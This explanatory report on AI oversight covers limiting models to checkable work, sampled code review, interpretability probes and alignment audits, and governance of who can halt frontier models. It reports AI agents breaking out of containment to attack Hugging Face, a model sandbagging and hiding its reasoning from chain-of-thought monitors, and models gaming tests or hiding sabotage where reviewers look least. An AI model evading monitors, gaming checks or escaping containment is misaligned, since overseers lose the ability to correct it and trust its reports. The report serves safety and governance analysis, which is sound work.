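A formally verified proof comes close to this ideal. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a small program to check that each step follows. People still have to read the theorem, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the statement concerns whole numbers that are both greater than five and less than three, the program will accept a proof of any conclusion about them, since no such numbers exist. A mathematician has to catch that kind of mistake, but this takes much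 less work than following a proof of several thousand lines.

Tests do a similar job for code, though less reliably. A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it can miss errors that occur only on other inputs.

Research direction is much harder to check. If a model recommends spending six months on one training method instead of another, the company eventually learns what the chosen method achieved, but not what the rejected one would have achieved. Long autonomous projects are also difficult, because small errors accumulate. If a project has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it finishes without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

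| Work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A program checks every step, and a mathematician reads the theorem | A theorem that doesn't express the intended claim |
| Code with good tests | Engineers run the tests | Faults on inputs the tests don't cover |
| A change meant to speed up training | Engineers time the new version against the old one | Side effects nobody measured, such as reasoning that is harder to monitor |
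| A set of safety tests for a successor model | Specialists repeat the tests and look for gaps | A crucial test that the model left out |
| A choice of research direction | The company waits for results | What the other directions would have produced |
| A project that a model runs alone for weeks | Reviewers read the result and parts of the log | An early mistake on which later steps depend |

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

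On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. In September, the company had claimed to have used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

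A mathematician who distrusts the model can still accept a manuscript with a Lean proof after running the checker and reading the theorem statement. Without a Lean proof, a specialist in the same narrow field has to follow the whole argument. If that took 20 hours per manuscript, checking 100 would take one specialist about a year of full-time work.

OpenAI could publish unchecked manuscripts without much danger as long as readers treated the theorems in them as conjectures, but unchecked code can do damage as soon as somebody runs it. If a model edits the software that trains its successor, a mistake can affect the successor before anyone reads the edit. A sensible limit would therefore depend on how much harm unchecked work could do as well as how hard it is to check.

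Developers could also permit more tasks by asking the model to supply a check, such as a formal proof, along with its answer. But the claims that matter most for oversight can't be formally proved. Nobody can write a Lean proof that a new training method makes models more honest, because honesty has no agreed mathematical definition. Judging such claims is a fuzzy task, the kind on which Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors.

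### What the published plans contain

No frontier developer appears to have published a commitment to limit its models to work that people can check. Bodkin and colleagues propose something close, comprehension audits that would require staff to stop developing AI-assisted research they can't explain, but their proposal is not company policy. Developers' own limits mostly depend on a model's capabilities, what it can access, or its stage of development.

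In the summer of 2026, OpenAI briefly decided one by one which uses of its models to allow. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each workload for safety. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research. The episode shows that a company can withhold permission task by task, but OpenAI was judging whether the model could escape, not whether people could check its work.

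The stage-by-stage limits that OpenAI described on 18 November follow the same logic. The company had announced in October that it would end internet access during frontier training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three barriers around a model in training. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and calls security staff.

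OpenAI gave three reasons for being strictest at this stage. Models in research have not finished their safety training and review. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. With the third reason, OpenAI acknowledges that people can't check the work as it happens, and it responds by limiting the damage the work can do.

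OpenAI loosens the limits on a model once staff start using it in their ordinary jobs. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure, which 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before that step, the company tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex. Staff who use Codex should by default have Auto-Review switched on, which refers actions that look risky back to the user. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* lists the company's main concerns at this stage as models that get around security restrictions, take data out of the company, or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

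Like Google DeepMind's second line of defence, these safeguards target dangerous actions and offer little protection against bad research. Auto-Review could warn about a command that deletes files, but it would have no risky command to flag if the model gave a misleading interpretation of an experiment. A safety review could cover this by asking whether staff can judge the kinds of work they plan to give the model. OpenAI's published description mentions testing the model but not the people who review its work.

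Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) comes closer to limiting what a model may do. It recommends that developers consider "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review to prevent excessive sabotage opportunities for AI models." Compartmentalization means dividing up access so that no single model has access to everything. For example, a model that writes training code might have no access to the monitoring system or the results of safety tests, so it could not hide the effects of a bad change.

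The policy also recommends showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which it says generally means unnoticed sabotage. This distinction is useful because a company can usually undo a bad change if somebody spots it soon enough. On that reading, a model could do any work whose faults would be noticed before they caused lasting harm.

But these measures are among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. The policy also says only that a developer's argument will probably need "some combination" of them, so a developer could leave out compartmentalisation and rely on monitoring. Anthropic's own plan to have AI check its development logs covers more work than people could read, but it depends on the AI reviewers being trustworthy.

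### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Without such a rule, a model could start helping to design its successor the day after it finished training, before anyone had studied it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

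The wait slows research only a little, because staff can keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The figure depends on a speculative model of how AI research speeds up, but the reasoning behind it is sound, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Continued use of the previous model also limits how much the wait can help oversight, because if people already struggle to check that model's research, they will struggle just as much during the 14 days.

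Two weeks is also a short time to learn how a new model behaves. OpenAI found some of its most serious failures only after staff had given a model long tasks. A test that lets a model work alone for two weeks would take up the whole wait and leave no time to investigate the results. annawang (2026) similarly notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear in large groups of agents or when models have memory.

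Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from the 14-day wait, with good reason, because otherwise safety research would fall further behind capability research. But alignment research is among the hardest work to check, and a model with hidden goals would have the most to gain from distorting it. During the wait, a model that people barely know could help write the tests for its successor. The rule therefore keeps the new model away from tasks such as speeding up training, where engineers can at least measure the result, but lets it work on problems where nobody has a reliable measure.

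The exemption also depends on separating safety work from other work, which is often hard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models better at following instructions, which helps with safety but also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides how to classify each project. Outside evaluators from METR, who began assessing the company in the autumn, could review these decisions if Anthropic gave them the project records.

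The proposal by annawang would make the rule stricter and easier to verify. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use that version of the model only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Testing a model is much narrower than using it as a safety researcher, so this version would close most of the gap left by Anthropic's exemption. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because otherwise it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to handle a specific incident.

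Anthropic's wait has a clear trigger and end but no standard of evidence. The limit expires on the fifteenth day whatever the tests have shown, unless the company extends it. Anthropic has separately linked a limit to test results. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company restricted the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company plans to assess the risks of internal training. Anthropic could come to use those assessments to decide what work a new model may do.

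### Checking a sample

Even work that people can check may be too plentiful to check in full. A company might then review a random sample, as tax authorities do with returns. Suppose people check 5 percent of a model's code changes, and each check catches 80 percent of the bad ones. The chance of catching any particular bad change is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. If the model makes several bad changes and each is equally likely to come up for review, the chance of catching at least one is:

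> 1 − (1 − share checked × share caught per check)^number of bad changes

For ten bad changes, that is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 percent. The table shows how the odds change if people check more.

| Share of changes checked | Chance of catching one particular bad change | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 34% | Almost zero |
| 25% | 20% | 89% | Almost zero |
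| 50% | 40% | 99% | About 0.01% |
| 100% | 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |

Checking a quarter of the changes would probably expose a model that often writes bad code. The company could then withdraw the model and, if it had kept good records, recheck the model's earlier work. Sampling is much worse at stopping every bad change, and even reviewing every change would usually let at least one of the ten bad ones through. That may be acceptable for ordinary bugs, but not when one hidden flaw could disable a monitor or let a model copy itself.

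A company can improve its odds of catching bad changes to sensitive code by choosing what to check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 affect security or monitoring. People have time to check 50, and they catch 80 percent of the bad changes they check. If they pick the 50 at random, they have a 4 percent chance of catching any given bad change. If they instead check all 20 sensitive changes and 30 of the others, the chance rises to 80 percent for the sensitive changes and falls to about 2.4 percent for the rest. This works only if the company can tell in advance which changes are sensitive. An apparently harmless edit to a shared library might alter the monitor, and a model that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to put its changes there.

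A reviewer who catches 80 percent of honest mistakes might catch a much smaller share of the flaws that a model deliberately hides.

### Where the limit could fail

Tests make work checkable only if they measure what people want, and models can exploit any difference. Suppose a program has to sort lists of names and is tested on 50 lists. A model could write code that recognises those lists and returns stored answers. Hidden tests would catch this, but if an AI system also writes the hidden tests, people have to trust that system. The estimates for the Backdoor Code game also suggest that overseers usually miss flaws that a much stronger model has hidden in programs that pass their ordinary tests. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe when the model that wrote it may have harmful goals.

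Work can also drift from permitted to forbidden without anybody deciding to allow it. A researcher might ask a model to fix a bug, then to find out why the bug appeared, then to propose a better design. A simple test can check the bug fix, while the design proposal is a research judgement, but the whole exchange might look like one coding session. Even if people can check every task, they can't check the choice of tasks in the same way. A model that picked which of 500 experiments to run could steer a research programme even if every result it reported was accurate.

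Someone has to decide which category a task belongs to, and the people best placed to decide usually want the model's help with it. An outside auditor could review a sample of these decisions, which is easier than reviewing the work. But this would not help if the auditor had to rely on the company's own description of each task.

The most valuable uses of models are among the hardest to check, so a strict limit would quickly mean giving up much of their value. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Much of this code has tests, so a limit might allow it in principle. But reviewers can't read it all, and each company has to judge for itself whether its tests are good enough.

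AI models now do more of the research than they did, though they are further along in coding. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so people would also need to check the estimate. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Those interventions are a form of checking, and they will probably become rarer as the models improve.

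A rule barring Claude from leading research would have had almost no effect on Anthropic in February 2026, before the company relied on the model for that work. By August, the rule would have affected about a quarter of the company's research and development. If Anthropic waits until reviewers fall behind to adopt such a rule, it may no longer have enough people who know how to do the work themselves.

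## Relying more on interpretability and alignment audits

A developer that can't check a model's work but still wants to use it can examine the model instead. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it behaves as it does. In an alignment audit, investigators deliberately search for hidden or unwanted goals. Good results from either could justify letting a model do research that nobody can fully check, because they would be evidence that the model isn't trying to mislead people, though the research could still contain honest mistakes.

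One test of GPT-6 Astra shows why a model's internals matter. OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something other than the question in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instruction, discussed the question anyway. Astra's chain of thought would have given a monitor no information about how it found the answer, although the network must have computed it somewhere.

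### How probes and features work

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers carry what the model has worked out so far, including things it never writes down. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build a probe that detects lying, researchers would:

1. collect answers that they know to be honest and answers that they know to be lies;
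2. run the model on both sets and record the activations at one of its layers;
3. find the weight for each activation that best separates the two sets;
4. test the probe on kinds of lies that the training examples did not include;
5. run it on the model's everyday work and send high scores to a reviewer.

The probe multiplies each activation (a) by its weight (w), adds the results and a constant (b), and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

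> Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation still takes little enough compute to run on everything a model does. OpenAI's newer monitors already inspect internal activity at every token.

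A probe only detects what it was trained to detect, so researchers need to know which of its training examples are lies. If they label a convincing lie as honest, the probe learns to miss similar lies. They will make this mistake more often when they can no longer judge a model's work.

Feature-level analysis doesn't require researchers to choose a question first. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, explains that this happens because a model can express more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers untangle them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of "features". Training minimises two costs at once:

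> Cost = (error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The error term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The other term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each set of activations with a few features, many of which match ideas that people recognise. An AI system then reads the text that activates each feature and proposes a label. Researchers can test the label by amplifying the feature. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

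Researchers can also trace how features trigger one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to trigger Austin. In principle, an investigator could use the same method to find out why a model recommended one research plan over another.

The maps are still far from complete. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million would be at most about 3 percent of the total, and a search for deceptive intent could easily miss an unmapped feature.

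### How an alignment audit works

An audit combines these tools with other methods. Investigators question the model, put it in simulated situations where it would gain by pursuing a hidden goal, and search its training data for anything that could have taught it such a goal. They also check which features are active when it does something odd. From this evidence they form a hypothesis, for instance that the model flatters whoever grades it. They then test the hypothesis by predicting what the model will do in a new situation, or by suppressing the relevant features to see whether the behaviour stops.

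Running an audit on an ordinary model doesn't show how good the audit is, because nobody knows what it should find. Researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models with a deliberate flaw, and give them to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. This produces a success rate, which a company could write into a fallback clause.

### What Anthropic has promised

In an essay published on 24 April 2025 (Gülen, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-run goal to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having a reliable version, even for very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses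 in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he did not promise that Anthropic would wait until it understood them. He suggested that democracies might use part of a lead over China to get interpretability ready, but thought a slowdown would be essentially impossible if both reached powerful AI at the same time. The 2027 goal is hard to check because he did not list the problems to be detected or give a detection rate.

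He expected that such scans would probably become a key part of testing models at AI Safety Level 4 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3 of that policy stopped using safety levels to set future controls, so interpretability never became a formal condition for release.

Anthropic replaced it with a goal on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 October. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would run systematic alignment assessments of its models, using interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also thoroughly test its arguments about alignment, probably by trying the assessments on model organisms. Anthropic was only moderately confident of achieving the interpretability part, but highly confident of achieving the rest. It warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might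 take longer than the time available before release.

Anthropic's goal was to assess a significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. For internal use, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary deployment before the assessment was finished, and Anthropic wrote that the officer usually would. A model could therefore start working on its successor while investigators were still looking for hidden goals. OpenAI, by contrast, requires an alignment evaluation of Astra before internal use.

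On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal. It reported that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence and that it had tested its arguments on model organisms, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It did not report whether interpretability had found anything that behavioural tests missed, which was the part it had been least sure of. Anthropic had also checked a sample of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught. It has set no new alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective.

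Three weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated R&D threshold, which triggered its plan for alignment assessments that use interpretability. In its Roadmap, Anthropic had expected to have consistent alignment audits in place by then, but it had just withdrawn the dated goal that set out the plan. The company may well be doing the work, but outsiders no longer have a published target to compare it with.

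### OpenAI looks beyond the chain of thought

OpenAI needs new evidence more urgently because it has relied most heavily on reading models' reasoning. In mid-2025, its researchers helped write a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model's lower monitorability showed the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

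Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on models' written reasoning. First, this reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise, and this puts training pressure on text the company had tried to leave alone. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any reasoning at all. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring.

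OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a fallback clause is in its system card for Astra, where it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. It named activation monitoring and confessions as possible replacements. In a confession, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards the report for honesty.

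OpenAI's statement names a trigger and a standard of evidence, but it gives no numerical threshold for the trigger and no test for the evidence. The action it describes could mean stopping training, withholding a release or something milder. OpenAI would presumably decide all of these points itself. The company said it would share more in the coming months.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is more informative than what it wrote. Monitorability fell, but the company released the model anyway, saying that its alignment evaluations gave it confidence. This shifted its reliance from monitoring to behavioural tests, which Astra can also undermine because it can sandbag undetected when told to.

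No published plan appears to specify how much more a developer would rely on interpretability if oversight fell behind, or when. A company could specify this in a few lines. For example, it might promise that if its monitors catch less than 90 percent of planted sabotage, it will stop using the model for research until auditors with access to model internals have found the planted flaw in nine of ten model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw) without being told what it is. Without such a commitment, a company can cite interpretability when the findings are reassuring and point out that the field is immature when they aren't.

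### What audits have found

Anthropic ran the best-known test of an alignment audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

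Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated. Three found it using a mix of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model, with no access to its internals or training data. Outside auditors often have the same limited access, so they may fail in the same way.

The success of three teams is encouraging, but they all examined the same model. They also knew they were playing a game, so they had good reason to expect a flaw. The researchers had installed the flaw by training the model on documents that described it, so a search of the training data could turn up text that more or less explained it. If a model developed an aim by itself, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

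Anthropic has since tried to automate alignment audits. In July 2025, its researchers reported that an AI agent found the cause of a planted flaw in about 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. When another agent pooled the findings from many investigations, the figure rose to 42 percent, still less than half. Pooling helps because findings differ between runs, and many runs are easy to carry out when the investigators are software.

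Evidence from problems that nobody planted is harder to interpret. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common when it suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test. Interpretability revealed a tendency that had arisen during normal training, and behavioural tests alone would have made the model look better than it was.

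*Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a larger search of the same kind. Anthropic identified sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. An automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and selected those in which one of these features was in its top 1 percent of activity. It then grouped the selected transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation became active.

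A search like this directs people to a few transcripts they might never have opened. But a cut-off at the top 1 percent will always flag something, however well the model behaves, so the number of flags doesn't measure how much misbehaviour there was. Nobody can calculate what share of the misbehaviour the search found either, because the total is unknown.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden problem depends heavily on whether audits find natural problems as often as planted ones. Suppose a company believes there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a hidden aim, and its audits find 75 percent of planted aims and never raise a false alarm. If the audits find natural aims just as often, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.7 percent. If natural aims are harder to find and the audits catch only 25 percent of them, the same clean result lowers it only to 7.7 percent.

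### Why a clean result is weak evidence

The case for looking inside a model rests on the intuition that a capable model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but that faking its internal processes should be much harder. Amodei compares judging a model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might reveal something, but nobody should rely on it.

Some interpretability researchers accept this criticism of behavioural tests but doubt that their own field can do much better. Current tools miss features and sometimes mislabel the ones they find. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't easily measure how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain many half-learned habits and special cases that don't fit neatly into features. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

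Above all, it is very hard to prove that something is absent. Finding a circuit for deceiving users is important evidence, but an investigator who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. It isn't clear whether people would need to understand 90 percent or 99.99 percent of a model to rule one out. These researchers conclude that interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, but that it won't by itself make anyone highly confident that a very capable model is safe.

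To justify carrying on when it can no longer check a model's work, a developer that falls back on audits needs them to show that the model has no hidden aims. Audits are much better at showing that a model has hidden aims, which would be a reason to stop.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing whether they could help detect users' harmful intent. In the results, published in March 2025, simple probes on the raw activations did better than probes built from the autoencoders' features, particularly when the requests differed from the training examples.

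That result is evidence against using features to detect problems that researchers can already describe and label. It is less relevant to searching for unknown problems, as the three successful teams in the Anthropic experiment did, because there are no labelled examples to train a probe on. It is reasonable to use probes for known dangers and features to suggest hypotheses, which investigators can then confirm by other means.

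### Whether the checks fail together

Interpretability could fail for the same reasons as the oversight it is meant to replace. People, or AI systems they trust, still have to label features and judge an auditor's conclusions. If a model's research is too difficult for reviewers to follow, some of the concepts it uses will be too. For example, a feature that activates when the model chooses a training method might represent a technical consideration or a preference about its successor, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the method could not tell which. Evaluation awareness can also distort several checks at once, because a model that recognises a test may change both its behaviour and the internal activity that goes with it.

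The evidence in Anthropic's risk assessments can be circular. In its assessment of a model that only certain customers could use, Anthropic judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Anthropic had seen earlier versions actively conceal things in rare cases. It also bases its estimate of how well a model can deceive partly on tests that a good deceiver would pass.

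Combining checks helps much less when the same flawed models can defeat all of them. Suppose a company uses three checks, such as a reasoning monitor, a set of probes and a behavioural audit, and each misses 20 percent of flawed models. If the misses are independent, only 0.8 percent of flawed models get past all three. But if 10 percent of flawed models can defeat every check, for example because they recognise all the tests, about 10 percent would get past all three, even though each check could still miss only 20 percent overall.

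In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman argues that developers may be able to catch and correct misalignment in early human-level AI even if they can't reliably prevent it. They would set up many largely independent checks, or "bumpers", to detect it. When one raised an alarm, they would find the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again until the warning signs disappeared. No single bumper has to be reliable, so interpretability could serve as one despite its current limitations.

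Repeated attempts create their own risk, though, because each time the company retrains and tests again, a model that is still flawed has another chance to pass the checks. This is true even if retraining fixes the flaw half the time and the checks never reject a sound model.

| Checks | Flawed models that pass a single round | Flawed models eventually approved with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 20% | 20% | 33% |
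| Three such checks, misses independent | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Three such checks, with 10% of flawed models able to defeat all of them | 10% | 18% |

The figures assume that retraining never teaches a model to hide its flaw better. Penalising whatever sets off a deception probe might do that. Developers can limit this risk by using some checks only for diagnosis and never in training, as OpenAI has tried to do with the chain of thought. The protection weakens if they keep adjusting the training until the model passes these checks too.

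There are good reasons to think that one check can fail without the others failing. A probe can flag deception in research that reviewers can't judge, because using it doesn't require following the model's mathematics. Investigators can score an audit on model organisms without understanding the models' research, because the people who planted the flaw know what it is. Interpretability can also improve other checks. For example, Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and got a more realistic result from its behavioural tests.

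A developer could also measure the overlap by running all its checks on the same 100 model organisms and counting how often they missed the same ones. A reasoning monitor and an audit that each missed 20 would share about four misses if their errors were independent. If they shared 15, the audit would add little, and the company should not rely on it when the monitor starts to fail. But this test would use planted flaws, and the overlap might be much larger for a model with aims of its own, which would have a reason to defeat every check.

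## Who can stop a model and what the law requires

A failed audit or a drop in what monitors catch has no effect unless someone with the authority to halt the model acts on it. At the largest developers, executives have that authority, and boards can intervene to varying degrees. American state laws mostly require a company to publish safety rules and follow them, but let the company choose the rules. The European Union asks for more, because developers that sign its code of practice agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

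### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company's monitors started to miss planted sabotage, its specialists would assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues would look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue. After deciding, they would send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

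Because the board and the Trust must also approve a report when marginal risk plays a major role, a more candid report is harder to approve. Two people can approve a report that concludes the risk is low, however weak the argument, but the board and the Trust must also approve one that acknowledges the industry's risk is high and justifies continuing by pointing to rivals. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, presumably including what counts as a "major role".

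The board could order a pause at any time, since it can replace the chief executive. The Trust's powers under the policy are narrower. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, but neither power lets it stop a model.

Employees are likely to notice failing monitors before any director does. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and to accept anonymous reports of policy breaches, which can go to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of the breach reports. But the policy does not require Anthropic to stop when monitoring gets worse, so an employee who objected to carrying on might have no breach to report.

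### OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the company last revised its Preparedness Framework. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees both the group and management.

The committee's power rests on company policy and on concessions OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, describes the most important ones. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security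 decisions. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is unusually good evidence that a body outside management can hold back a frontier model, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

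The committee has practical weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them with oversight. As of September, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second director who serves only the foundation by late October 2026, and it had not done so when the coalition published its report. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Releasing a model presumably qualifies, but continuing to train one that has become harder to monitor might not. In its November description of how models advance from research to release, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

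Staff far below the committee can also decide to carry on. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating suspicious agent activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures. Its power to block a release would not have helped, because the danger came from a test.

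*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the internal councils of company staff that approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The 2025 Frontier Safety Framework does not give a vote to an outside body or a committee of independent directors. The company says it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That could prompt a government to act, but the company would first have to conclude that the risk was serious.

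### Who can rewrite the rules

A company that finds its own clause inconvenient can change it. The table shows who has to agree and when outsiders find out.

| Policy | Who controls changes | When the public learns of them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | By the day they take effect |
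| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation; management decides | No stated deadline |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety, security and legal chiefs or executives propose them; the legal department runs the process | Within 30 days after a material change |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | The company's own governance bodies | No stated deadline |

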